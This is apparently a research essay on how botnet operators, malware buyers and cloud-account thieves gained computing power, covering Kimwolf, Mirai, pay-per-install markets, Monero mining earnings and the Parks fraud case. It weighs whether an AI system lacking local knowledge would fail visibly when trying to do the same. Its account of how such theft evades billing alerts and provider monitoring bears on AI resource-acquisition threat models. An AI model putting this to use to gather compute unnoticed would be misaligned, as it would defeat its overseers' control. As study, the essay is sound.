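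On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized domain names and servers used by four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, and police in Canada and Germany moved against suspected operators. The botnets had together infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Court records cited in CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* indicate that Kimwolf was running again by May.

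KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on 20 May, accused of running the Kimwolf botnet. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, and no court has convicted him. Krebs's sources say the other main suspect is a 15-year-old in Germany.

According to a special agent's affidavit, American investigators connected the Ottawa man to Kimwolf because the same internet addresses appeared in the records of a Google account in his real name and of chat accounts that supported the botnet. He had apparently used VPNs or similar services to hide his address, but not every time. If the affidavit is right, he made much the same mistake as Netkairo sixteen years earlier, while running a botnet that was technically far more advanced than Mariposa.

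Krebs had already named the man in February, using information that anyone could buy or look up. In databases of leaked logins, for example, only two email addresses shared a certain password, and one of them contained the man's name. Kimwolf's operator, who used the nickname Dort, had meanwhile flooded Krebs and Brundage with attacks, published their personal details and claimed responsibility for false emergency calls that sent police to Brundage's home. The Ottawa man told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had left the internet behind in 2021 and that someone must be impersonating him.

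### Four kinds of knowledge

The table sorts these cases into the four kinds of knowledge defined earlier. The entries for Kimwolf rest partly on allegations.

| Botnet | General skill | Target knowledge | Market knowledge | Concealment knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariposa | Little, since the gang bought the software | Little for infecting PCs; a corruptible employee for the recovery | Good suppliers, but poor use of the botnet | Hid behind a VPN, but kept open records and paid in the leader's own name |
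| Mirai | Considerable, since the authors wrote the malware | Weaknesses common to many devices | Close knowledge of DDoS attacks and those who profit from them | Used nicknames, but drew attention and left clues |
| Copies of Mirai | Enough to run or alter published code | Mostly included in the code | Little needed to begin | Varied; Krebs traced Kaye through online clues |
| Kimwolf | Considerable | A little-known weakness in proxy services | Enough to sell access to other criminals | Allegedly used VPNs, but not consistently |

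None of these operators had to know anything about most of the people whose machines they took over. They needed facts about a type of device or service, and each fact gave them access to many thousands of machines. An operator could find such a fact, as Mirai's creators and Kimwolf's operators did, or get it from someone else, as the people who copied them did. These cases support those who doubt that ignorance of local facts would stop an AI system.

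Specialised knowledge of its targets still made a large difference to Kimwolf. The weakness in the proxy services gave the botnet access to devices that its competitors could not reach, and its growth slowed once companies had fixed the weakness. Someone starting a similar botnet a few months later would have needed a different weakness or a proxy service that hadn't been fixed. Published methods may no longer work well by the time an operator uses them.

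Market knowledge affected income more clearly than it affected botnet size. If Mariposa had 750,000 machines, its 3,000 euros a month came to 0.4 cents per machine. The click-fraud botnet that Mirai's creators ran for at most three months earned at least $60,000 a month from a little over 100,000 devices, or up to 60 cents per device. That is about 150 times as much, though the comparison is rough because the Mariposa figure covers rental income and leaves out whatever the gang stole directly. Even so, the Mariposa gang apparently made much less money from several times as many machines.

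Someone who wanted the machines themselves could do without much of this market knowledge. Jha and his partners needed to understand Minecraft servers and online advertising to make money from their botnets, but not to infect cameras. Of these four cases, though, only Mariposa consisted of ordinary PCs rather than devices with little computing power, and its operators had the least technical skill.

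### Were the builders novices?

The youth of the people involved in Mirai and Kimwolf, which news reports emphasize, does not show that they knew little. The evidence does suggest that building a large botnet took little knowledge in the case of Mariposa, whose operators were the oldest. By the time they built Mirai, its creators had written malware, run a company in the field and attacked a university for almost two years. The FBI agent who said that they did nothing high level was comparing them with the best professional hackers, or perhaps with the government hackers whom some people had suspected, not with the average computer user.

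The Ottawa suspect also had long experience, about ten years by the time Kimwolf appeared, if KrebsOnSecurity's claims about him are true. The site links him to accounts on criminal forums from 2015, when he was about 12. Dort later became known for software that helped players cheat at Minecraft, and by 2022 was selling a program that got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The suspect admits making a Minecraft cheat but denies the later activities. Krebs's sources give only the German suspect's age and alleged role, so we can't tell from his case how much anyone needed to know.

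Few 20-year-olds have had a long career at a security company or a manufacturer of internet cameras. Mirai's creators had to learn from study, other hackers and trial and error, all of which were available to them as teenagers. They also had plenty of time to practise. A person of 20 may have spent thousands of hours attacking game servers and seeing what worked.

It is also unclear who contributed the new ideas. Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, and several people may have worked on both. The criminal complaint calls the Ottawa man a principal administrator, but someone can run a botnet without having discovered the weakness that made it grow, as Mariposa's operators certainly did. Skill also varies among the people connected with a botnet, and a customer may know less than his supplier.

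### Botnets missing from the record

Careless operators are easier to identify, so the ones whose skills we know about are unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of all operators are careless, and police catch half of those but only a tenth of the careful ones. Five out of six people arrested would then be careless, and court files would make operators in general look worse at concealment than they are. The skilled programmers who wrote Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows PCs from 2008, are missing from these comparisons because they have not been publicly identified.

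The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because these botnets are well known for having grown large, and people who failed early are missing. The FBI says that Škorjanc sold his software to hundreds of other criminals, according to eWeek's *Authorities ID Mariposa Botnet Creator*, and Mariposa was the largest and most notorious botnet built with it. The Spanish gang shows that people with little skill could succeed with bought software, but not how often they did. If 300 people bought the program and only three built large botnets, for example, the success rate would be one percent. Most of the others may have given up, attracted the police or been content with a few hundred machines.

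The prediction is that an ignorant operator would fail visibly while still controlling very little. None of the operators described here failed at that stage, but anyone who had would not have become famous for a large botnet. Small botnets also don't necessarily fail visibly. Bustamante told Dark Reading that hundreds of thousands of botnets were small enough not to attract attention. He gave no basis for the number, but if he was even roughly right, many people ran small botnets that never grew large, and were not caught.

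## What could be bought instead of learned?

The Mariposa gang paid other people for its bot program, command servers and protection from antivirus software. Other criminals bought infected machines as well. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) explains why so many criminals came to specialise. Malware makes money only if somebody writes it, spreads it, keeps antivirus software from detecting it and collects the proceeds, and few people can do all of that well.

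Usually, one group infects machines, another writes software and sells or rents it, and a third pays for both and makes money from the result, for instance by mining. The third group needs the least technical skill. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) reports that in 2022 RedLine, a program that steals data from infected PCs, cost $125 to $200 a month, or $1,000 for unlimited use. It came with a control panel for collecting the stolen data and producing new copies of the program.

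Customers could even buy knowledge of their targets. Zeus, a program that appeared in 2007 and stole money through victims' online banking, needed a file describing each bank's website. According to *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), the first users paid several thousand dollars for Zeus and then bought these files or wrote their own. After the source code leaked, the market for the program itself disappeared, so suppliers charged a monthly fee to configure and maintain it. A customer could then use Zeus against a bank without knowing how the bank's website worked.

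Buying information instead of learning it only works for facts that many customers want. A supplier can sell a description of a large bank's website again and again, but few people would pay to know who checks the server at a particular bakery.

### Infections by the thousand

A pay-per-install service lets customers run a program on other people's PCs without learning how to break into them. The customer supplies the program, chooses how many machines should run it and in which countries, and pays. Many services get the machines from affiliates, who infect PCs by whatever method they know best, such as adding malware to pirated software. Each affiliate installs a small program called a downloader, which fetches the customers' programs from the service and runs them. The downloader also reports the affiliate's identifier, so the service knows whom to pay.

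Caballero and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the downloaders and requested customers' malware, but they did not run it on anyone's PC or claim payment for an installation. Because the services sent different programs to different countries, the researchers made most of their requests through connections in 15 countries. They collected more than a million downloads containing 9,153 different files. They ran these files in a closed laboratory and sorted them by the network traffic they produced.

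A security company had recently listed the 20 most common families of malware, and the researchers found 12 of them among the downloads. The true number may have been higher, because the researchers could not identify three others and did not infiltrate every service. Buying infections was normal practice among the people behind the most widespread malware of the time, not just among beginners.

A thousand infections cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 in other European countries, and usually less than $10 elsewhere. The differences partly reflect what customers did with the machines. Sellers of fake antivirus software need victims who can read the warnings and have a way to pay, so they concentrated on Europe and the United States. Spammers need little more than an internet address, so the operators of Rustock, a spam botnet, took machines everywhere. Cryptocurrency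 miners are more like spammers, because they can use a processor in any country.

At these prices, infected machines cost little compared with what mining could earn. By the earlier estimate, the criminals who mined Monero in May 2018 needed about 760,000 infected PCs. Those infections would have cost between $5,000 and $137,000, while the coins were worth around $560,000 a month. The comparison combines prices from 2011 with earnings from 2018, and it leaves out the cost of replacing machines that owners cleaned or threw away. Still, prices would have had to rise a lot before mining on bought machines became unprofitable.

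Customers shared the infected PCs with other customers' malware. Caballero and colleagues ran one downloader in their laboratory and let it fetch other programs. Within ten minutes it had fetched more than ten, including downloaders from a competing service, which then fetched more malware. Every extra program makes the owner more likely to notice and clean the PC, so affiliates who install more programs earn more money but make the earlier infections less valuable. A customer running a miner would also have to share the processor with any other miner on the PC.

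Some affiliates bought infections from the same service they sold them to. Caballero and colleagues suspect these affiliates were exploiting a difference in price. The service could charge several customers for one machine while paying an affiliate for it only once, so each customer might pay less than the affiliate received. An experienced trader could profit from this difference without infecting any machines, but a newcomer probably wouldn't have known about it.

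Customers usually had to disguise their own malware from antivirus software. They changed the files every 11 days on average, and more often for the most common malware families. But other sellers offered software that did this, so customers needed to know what to buy more than how it worked.

Pay-per-install also made botnets easier to rebuild after a takedown. If defenders cut off all the machines of someone who had built a botnet himself, he had to infect new ones, whereas a customer could order more. Caballero and colleagues concluded that infections were cheap enough for botnet operators to start again from nothing. They recommended that police identify and arrest the people who ran the services, because others could easily replace a service that had only lost its servers.

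A more open trade in installations grew up alongside the criminal one. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) describes networks that installed programs such as unwanted advertising software, often bundled with something the user had chosen to download. The programs' developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. The networks caused over 60 million attempted downloads a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. The criminal trade also continued, as the more recent arrests of SmokeLoader's customers show.

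### What did the miners earn?

Mining software was cheaper than most other malware. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil looked through criminal forums, they found disguised Monero miners selling for $35 on average and a website that made customised ones for $13. Some programmers gave their miners away and kept 2 percent of the coins. Others sold complete packages with a botnet, a miner, a guarantee period and later updates.

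The same researchers produced the best available evidence of what mining campaigns earned. They started with 4.5 million files that antivirus companies and researchers had collected between 2007 and 2019. They normally treated a file as malware if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and they kept only files related to mining. This left about a million miners and 213,000 supporting programs.

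Miners have to give a pool a wallet address to get paid, which makes the money hard to hide. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found these addresses by reading the files and by running them on isolated machines to see what they sent. They grouped files into one campaign if the files paid the same wallet, were installed by the same program, or shared certain servers. For example, if program A paid wallet 1, program B paid wallet 2, and both came from the same private server, they would count as one campaign with two wallets.

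The researchers had to avoid linking unrelated users by accident. Free mining programs often donate a little of their work to their developers, so thousands of unrelated users might appear to pay the same wallet. The researchers removed 14 such donation wallets. They also did not group files just because the same known pay-per-install botnet had delivered them, since two customers of one service may be unrelated.

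Many pools publish how much they have paid each wallet. From July 2018 to April 2019, the researchers collected these records for all the wallets they had found. They converted the coins into dollars at the rate on the day of payment, or at an average of $54 per coin if they didn't know the day. The Monero campaigns had earned about 741,000 coins, worth roughly $58 million.

The largest campaign earned about $20 million of this. The ten largest together earned about 441,000 coins, more than the other 2,225 campaigns combined. Based on the paper's table of the number of campaigns in each group, 90 percent of campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each, although the paper's text gives 99 percent.

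A campaign may include more than one person or gang. If several customers bought the same package from a seller the researchers didn't recognise, their files might share a server and be grouped into one campaign. Some of the largest earners may therefore have been suppliers with many customers. This would make earnings look more concentrated than they were and hide some of the people who succeeded with bought tools.

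### Skill or timing?

The next table compares campaigns by earnings. "Bought infections" covers only three pay-per-install botnets that the researchers could recognise, so the true shares were probably higher. The last column adds up the shares of campaigns that began in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

| Coins earned | Campaigns | Bought infections | Disguised program files | Disguised mining traffic (two methods) | Began before 2017 |
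|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% and 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% and 6.5% | 32.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 9.4% | 3.8% | 9.4% and 3.8% | 56.6% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 13.3% | 0% | 26.7% and 20.0% | 100% |

Bought infections were ten times as common among the highest-earning campaigns as among the lowest. But the highest group had only 15 campaigns, so the 13.3 percent with bought infections were just two campaigns. Across all groups, the percentages work out to a few dozen campaigns with recognisable bought infections. About a third of these earned more than 100 coins, compared with about a tenth of the other campaigns. Buying infected machines seems to have helped, or people who already had money may have bought more of them, but most buyers still earned little.

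The evidence on whether disguise raised earnings is mixed. High earners disguised their mining traffic more often, perhaps because knowing how to hide it made them successful. But they may also have had more reason to hide it, since pools that banned suspicious wallets mostly looked for ones with a large number of machines. Disguising the program files made no visible difference to earnings, and none of the 15 largest campaigns did it consistently enough for the researchers to count them as doing so.

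Starting early is much more strongly linked to success. All 15 of the largest campaigns began before 2017, compared with about 6 percent of the smallest. In the same data, about 44 percent of the campaigns that began before 2017 earned more than 100 coins, compared with about 7 percent of those that began later. Early campaigns had more time to earn, and more than half of the 15 largest lasted four years. Early campaigns also had fewer competitors for the limited supply of new coins, so a PC earned far more of them in 2014, when Monero was new, than in 2018.

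The dollar value of what these campaigns earned depended heavily on the coin's price when they were paid. One of the ten largest received 21,389 coins worth $42,000 at the time of payment, while another received 22,520 coins worth $5 million. The first began in September 2014, when a coin cost a few dollars at most, and the second in June 2016, before a large rise in the price. The five of the top ten that had begun by January 2015 together earned a fifth of all the coins in the study but only about 1 percent of the dollars. Nobody knows when any of these operators sold, though, and those who kept their early coins for a few years would have made much more.

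Some operators seem to have been skilled. Two of the ten largest campaigns, worth about $2 million and $5 million, left only six and nine files in the researchers' collection. Either each file infected an unusual number of PCs or the operators kept most of their files away from antivirus companies. It also helped to know in 2014 that home computers could profitably mine a new currency, and most buyers seem to have learned this only after it became a popular topic on the forums. We can't separate this knowledge from luck, because the data don't include people who backed other new currencies and earned nothing.

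Entry was therefore easy and large earnings were rare, but a campaign that earned little had not necessarily failed. At the average rate of $54 per coin, 100 coins were worth $5,400, and less than one coin covered the price of a $35 miner. The earnings of a campaign in the lowest group could have been a good return for a bored teenager or a disappointment to someone who had spent three months on it, and the data do not distinguish these cases.

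Earnings also do not measure how much computing an operator controlled. Each coin took more guesses as competition grew, so someone who earned 50 coins in 2018 had probably used many more PCs than someone who earned 50 in 2014. The latecomers earned the fewest coins, but counting machines would make them look more successful. The price of Monero would not have mattered to an operator who wanted the processors themselves.

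The data leave out many beginners. The researchers found about 5,000 campaigns identified by email address, but nearly all used a pool that published no payments. Someone who bought a miner and never infected anybody would not appear either. The share of buyers who failed must therefore be higher than the payment records suggest, though we don't know by how much. The records also end in April 2019, before Monero switched to its current puzzle, which probably made hijacked PCs more useful to miners.

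### Mining in the browser

Coinhive's browser mining made it even easier to use other people's machines. A website's owner only had to add some code to a page, and didn't have to infect PCs, evade antivirus software for months or know anything about the visitors. Some people also put the code on websites they had broken into, which took more skill.

The difficult part was getting visitors. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite a 2018 study by Konoth and colleagues that found 1,735 websites mining in their visitors' browsers and estimated their combined revenue at $188,878 a month, an average of $109 per site. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil warn that such estimates are unreliable because researchers must guess how many visitors a site has, how long they stay and how fast their devices are. Even if the true average was several times higher, a site with few visitors would have earned almost nothing.

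Websites could no longer earn money through Coinhive after it closed in 2019. Customers who had learned only how to use it had to find another supplier or give up.

### Sellers who cheat

Suppliers could also take a customer's money and deliver nothing. Criminals call such sellers rippers. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) argue that rippers made criminals' open chat rooms almost useless as markets. Buyers there could not inspect the goods, did not know the sellers and could hardly complain to the police.

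If four in five sellers are cheats and a buyer cannot tell which, he will have to pay five times on average to get a miner that works, so a $35 miner will cost him an average of $175. In general, if a share *c* of sellers cheat, the average cost is the price divided by 1 − *c*. Herley and Florêncio call this a tax on every transaction, and it falls most heavily on people who know nobody in the business.

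The tax also drives away honest sellers. A buyer who expects to lose his money four times out of five will offer only about a fifth of what the goods are worth to him. A seller with good malware would do better to use it himself or sell it to people who already trust him. As honest sellers leave, the share of cheats rises and buyers offer even less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

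Herley and Florêncio conclude that there are two underground economies. In one, people who work in gangs or with partners they trust avoid losing money to cheats and make most of the profit. The other operates in chat rooms and consists of newcomers, people without skills or allies, and those who want to cheat them. The goods sold there are easy to acquire but hard to turn into money, such as stolen card numbers that a seller would rather sell for pennies than use. If this is right, a buyer who knows little can find many offers and still have no access to the good suppliers.

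Herley and Florêncio also doubt the large sums reported for this trade. Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Riches Are Hard To Come By* quotes their explanation that the published estimates add up the claims of anonymous participants, including rippers, so the worst liars have the most influence on the average. They add that exaggerated figures attract new criminals who earn very little but do a lot of damage.

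The argument is strong for anonymous chat rooms but doesn't hold for every criminal market. Pay-per-install services delivered real infections on a large scale in 2010, a year after the argument appeared. One reason may be that their customers could check part of what they bought. A customer who bought a thousand installs could have his program report back from each machine, and would notice if only 300 did. He couldn't easily tell how many other customers were on the same machines, and the services oversold by putting too many customers on each one.

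Criminal forums also have ways to reduce cheating. Moderators ban dishonest sellers, buyers leave reviews, and on some forums a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) compared forum markets that supported trade with others that did not, and found that the successful ones resembled each other more than the unsuccessful ones did. Among other things, it helped if the people who ran a market did not trade there. A buyer who knows which forums work can avoid much of the cheating, but finding that out takes knowledge of the market.

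Reviews are only useful if they are honest. Collier and colleagues quote a satisfied customer who said he was mining about $40 of cryptocurrency a day with a botnet someone had set up for him, and would soon leave his job. They also quote a customer of another supplier who had more than a week of interruptions, received half the server capacity he had paid for, and was blocked when he asked for a refund. A newcomer reading the forum could not tell whether the first customer was telling the truth or was a friend of the seller.

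A buyer who knows too little to avoid being cheated still risks fairly little, since he loses one payment and one attempt, and can try another seller if he has money left. A dishonest seller who disappears with $35 may even be less dangerous to him than an honest one whose records can identify the buyer, as happened to SmokeLoader's customers.

### Work that nobody wants to do

Buyers also depended on suppliers to keep everything working. Collier and colleagues studied this work through eleven interviews with people involved in booters, services that carry out DDoS attacks for a fee, and through more than 70 million archived posts from 25 forums and chat sites. They expected to learn about the various jobs, and found that most of the work was tedious.

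A booter needs a website, a way of taking payments, and servers or a botnet to produce the attacks. Hosting companies shut the servers down when they notice how they are being used, so somebody has to keep finding new ones and moving the service. Somebody also has to answer customers who can't log in, have paid twice or don't understand the website. Booters were short of competent people willing to manage the servers, and when one left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers.

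Most people who did this work were not highly skilled. According to Collier and colleagues, they relied on rules of thumb heard from others or found by trial and error, and often did not know why their precautions worked. This supports the view that an operator can manage without deep technical knowledge. But some of the rules concerned what particular hosting and payment companies would tolerate, which is knowledge about targets and concealment that a programming textbook doesn't contain. The operators learned these rules by losing servers and accounts, so they could make many mistakes and still continue.

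Automation would have saved these groups much of the work, but many lacked the skill for it. Patience could substitute for general programming skill, so a poor programmer who couldn't write software to move a service to a new server could stay up at night and move it by hand.

Many of those who sat up at night eventually stopped. A former booter operator told the researchers that the service had been easy to set up but that keeping it powerful took all his attention, and after almost a year he no longer cared. Another person wrote in a chat channel that he had got bored with his Mirai-based botnet and deleted it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary of a later version of the study, concludes that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system.

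That conclusion rests on interviews and posts, not on a count of how careers ended. The interviewees had answered requests on booter websites and chat channels, and operators of more profitable businesses might be less bored, or at least less willing to talk. If the conclusion holds for booters, however, many operations ended because their owners got tired of them, without being detected or dismantled. The end of an operation is therefore poor evidence that somebody made a mistake.

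Mining also needed upkeep, because miners had to be updated each time Monero changed its puzzle. After the change in April 2018, about 25 percent of the campaigns that earned fewer than 100 coins kept working, compared with about 58 percent of those that earned between 100 and 1,000. After two more changes, in October 2018 and March 2019, only 3.5 percent of all campaigns were still producing valid guesses. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected their last data soon after the March change, however, so some operators may have updated their miners later. Operators who could still connect to their bots could update them easily, but a customer who had only bought one installation on each PC had no such connection and had to pay for new installations.

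The outdated miners often kept running, so the victims still paid for the electricity, but the operators earned nothing because no pool would accept the miners' guesses. An operator who didn't follow Monero news might have needed some time to work out why his income had stopped.

Customers could pay someone else to do the upkeep, but they then depended on that supplier's willingness to keep doing it, and on the supplier's own suppliers. One booter operator told Collier and colleagues that 70 percent of his attack capacity came from other sites. Another said that if his service went down, it would take down more others than he could count on his fingers and toes.

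## How were cloud accounts and AI access stolen?

Someone who steals a cloud account avoids most of the upkeep that wore out the people who ran booters, because the cloud company keeps the machines running and replaces the ones that break. The thief needs a way in, and a new one whenever the company or its customer closes the account.

### Where the accounts came from

Some thieves guess passwords with a program that tries one after another. Some search published computer code for access keys that programmers forgot to remove. Others use login details that malware such as RedLine copied from somebody's PC. Thieves who don't run such malware can buy the details from someone who does. Still others open new accounts under false names and never pay the bill.

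Stolen login details seem to matter more than clever break-ins, at least in the cases that security companies investigate. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reviews about a year of attacks on cloud customers. In every case where intruders got past the outer edge of the customer's systems, they used valid accounts. They got the login details from sources including public leaks, programmers' compromised computers and helpdesk employees they had tricked. Recorded Future sells information about such threats, so it has an interest in customers worrying about them, but it has a less obvious reason to emphasize one method over another.

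Attackers benefit from the uniformity of the big cloud platforms, as Recorded Future points out, because a thief can apply what he learns about one customer's account to many others. Public tools also automatically find customers' wrong settings and outdated software. Recorded Future rates the effort of exploiting these as low, at two on a scale where five is very high, though this is its analysts' judgement. Many customers lack staff who know how to secure a cloud system, so the intruder sometimes knows more than the customer.

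### Exposed keys and decoys

In October 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described thieves who took keys to Amazon's cloud from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The thieves took the keys within five minutes of their being posted and used them to mine Monero (The Hacker News, 2024). Nobody can read all new code that quickly, so they almost certainly used a program that searched for keys continuously.

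Writing such a program takes general skill but no knowledge of the people who leak their keys, since the program finds them. But the five-minute figure comes from one campaign, and campaigns that fast may be rare. Such speed also puts beginners at a disadvantage, because if several programs watch the same website, the slower ones will mostly find keys that somebody else is already using or that the owner has cancelled.

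Researchers set up decoys, called honeypots, to measure how many people are looking for exposed systems. A decoy has no real users, so anyone who tries to use it is probably an intruder or a researcher. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) used decoys that imitated AI systems left open to the internet, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions from several groups in 40 days, or about 875 a day. According to Techzine, attempts to exploit such a system begin within hours of it appearing in the results of services that scan the whole internet.

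Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems and so benefits from reporting a large number. A few automated programs could have produced most of the 35,000 sessions, so we can't reliably estimate from that count how many people were involved.

Everyone behind those sessions failed to recognise a decoy, though. Such ignorance should lead to visible failure, and to some extent it did, because the researchers saw how the attackers worked and linked one operation to a nickname. But an operator whose program tries thousands of addresses loses very little when one of them is a decoy. The security company that observed the failure could publish what it saw but had no power over the operator's other accounts.

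### The man in Mykolaiv

On 9 January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in the southern city of Mykolaiv. They accuse him of breaking into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest online retailers, starting in 2021, using a password-guessing program he wrote himself, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. Police say the accounts gave him access to the system for managing the service, and that he created more than a million virtual machines to mine cryptocurrency. A virtual machine is a share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one, and is what cloud customers usually rent.

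Authorities named neither the man nor the American company (OCCRP, *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker*, 2024). Europol (2024) puts his earnings at more than $2 million, while Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminal behind multi-million-dollar cryptojacking operation arrested in Ukraine* (2024) gives almost $2 million. All of these claims are allegations by police and Europol, not court findings.

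The cloud company reported hijacked customer accounts to Europol in January 2023. By then the man had been taking over accounts for between one and two years. The company may have noticed individual thefts much earlier and closed those accounts without calling the police. Europol passed the information to Ukraine, and the arrest came twelve months after the company's report. If the police are right that he mined for more than two years, he was probably still mining when the company went to Europol, and perhaps for months afterwards.

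The figure of a million machines needs the same caution as the size of a botnet. It must be the number he created over the whole two years, and very probably far fewer were running at any one time. The $2 million comes to $2 per machine. By the earlier estimate for May 2018, a PC mining Monero earned about $2.80 a month, so at that rate the average machine worked for only about three weeks, and about 30,000 would have been running at once. Coin prices and competition changed after 2018, and he may have mined something other than Monero, so the true number running at once could be several times higher or lower.

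He needed enough general skill to write the password program and to create and control so many machines. He also needed to know how the provider's login system responded to repeated guesses, because many companies block someone who keeps getting passwords wrong. He could have learned this by trial and error, though some of his attempts would have been blocked. He also had to find out how to start machines through the accounts he had taken over, which any customer of the service could learn. He didn't need to know anything about the 1,500 account holders, though he relied on their passwords being weak.

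Ukrainian police announced a similar arrest in June 2025. Antoniuk reports in *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency* that they accuse a 35-year-old man from Poltava of breaking into more than 5,000 accounts at an international hosting company and mining on its machines. They estimate that the company lost $4.5 million, which isn't comparable with the other man's earnings. Police say he had been attacking companies since at least 2018 and found the weaknesses in their systems from public sources. If so, some of what he knew about his targets was available to anyone who looked, including a system trained on public text. He had also collected ready-made tools and accounts on hacker forums, and he moved house often to avoid the police.

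### Parks and the imaginary students

Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, opened his own cloud accounts, rather than breaking into someone else's, and left the bills unpaid. Between January and August 2021, he obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two companies and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors did not name the companies but said they were headquartered in Seattle and Redmond. DCD concludes that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft.

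Parks registered the accounts under various names, some of them with email addresses from companies he ran, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. New customers usually can't rent thousands of powerful machines at once, so he had to persuade the providers to trust him. He told one that he was building a global training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. The providers raised his limits and agreed to let him pay later, according to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024). SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that they also gave him access to graphics processors.

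While he was still mining, the providers asked about his unusual usage and growing debts, but he put them off. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports from the charges that one provider suspended some of his accounts for non-payment and fraud, but that twice he was using a new one within a day. He had five accounts there in all. The Register gives the losses as $2.58 million at that provider and $969,731 at the other. The first figure averages more than half a million dollars per account, so suspending accounts did not prevent large losses or keep him out.

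Police arrested Parks on 13 April 2024, about 39 months after he started and 32 months after he stopped. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The judge left the amount he must repay to be decided later.

Parks relied on knowing how cloud companies do business. They want customers who will grow, they often extend credit to such customers, and someone there has the authority to raise a limit when the explanation sounds reasonable. Without this knowledge, he would have had only a new customer's allowance. He could also apply like any ordinary customer, and he apparently kept telling the same kind of false story about himself until someone believed it. He would have lost little each time a company refused him.

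He also needed some technical skill, since he ran tens of thousands of powerful machines over the course of the scheme. In a YouTube video the following year, he claimed to have spent ten days writing a program to do this and said, "I didn't work the rest of the year". He was promoting himself as a self-made millionaire at the time, so the claim deserves little trust. Opening new accounts and answering the providers' questions must also have taken some time.

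His knowledge of concealment was patchier. According to The Register, he used a VPN when he created the accounts at one provider, but he registered them through companies he owned. Court documents show transfers of $9,999 within minutes of one another, just below the $10,000 threshold at which American businesses must report certain payments. He knew the limit, but repeated transfers of the same amount are hard to explain, and splitting payments to stay under the limit is itself an offence.

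### How does the theft come to light?

The simplest way to notice the theft is from the bill, but a customer who looks at the account only when the monthly bill arrives could pay for several weeks of someone else's mining. The loss is roughly the thief's daily spending multiplied by the number of days until somebody acts, so a daily warning about spending can greatly reduce it, even though the warning doesn't make the theft any harder.

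A fraudulently opened account has no legitimate customer to notice that the bill is wrong, so the provider has to find the fraud from the pattern of use or from a missing payment. By letting Parks pay later, the providers also delayed the point at which they could notice a missing payment.

An account's limits cap the number of machines or requests even if nobody is watching, so a thief with a stolen key can use no more than that until he finds a way to raise the limits. However, the limits don't reveal the theft unless the thief uses up the allowance and the customer's own programs stop working.

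Providers and customers also use automated monitoring to look for unusual activity. A security specialist quoted by MSSP Alert said that abnormal logins or a jump in consumption may be the only obvious signs of stolen AI access. The individual steps tend to look legitimate because the thief logs in with a real key and makes ordinary requests. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam (2026) lists some signs that appear only in the overall pattern, such as a sudden increase in requests or activity in a region that the customer doesn't normally use.

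A jump in a cloud bill stands out more when the customer usually spends little. If a thief uses $1,000 worth of computing a day for 30 days, a firm that normally pays $200 a month would get a bill 151 times as large as usual. At a firm that normally pays $200,000, the bill would rise by 15 percent, which a busy month might explain. When the thief first uses the key, he may not know which kind of firm it belongs to, so he may lack knowledge he needs to conceal the theft.

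The warning also has to reach someone who understands it. A company's finance department may see the bill while its security staff see the logins. Morin recommends that both departments review unexpected rises in spending on AI models or cloud services. The advice is plausible, since an accountant may assume an engineer started the machines.

Customers' complaints help the provider connect thefts that look unrelated. In the Ukrainian case, each of the 1,500 account holders could see only their own account, but the provider could see all of them and reported a series of break-ins to Europol. An operator who spreads his activity over many victims therefore gives each of them less reason for alarm but leaves the provider with more evidence.

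In both of the fully described cases, the provider noticed the theft well before anyone stopped the operator. Parks's provider closed accounts and then let him open others. The Ukrainian suspect remained free for a year after the provider reported him. The prediction of visible failure is partly right, because the providers did notice, but only after the operators had obtained a large amount of computing power, not during their first attempts.

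### From stolen accounts to stolen AI

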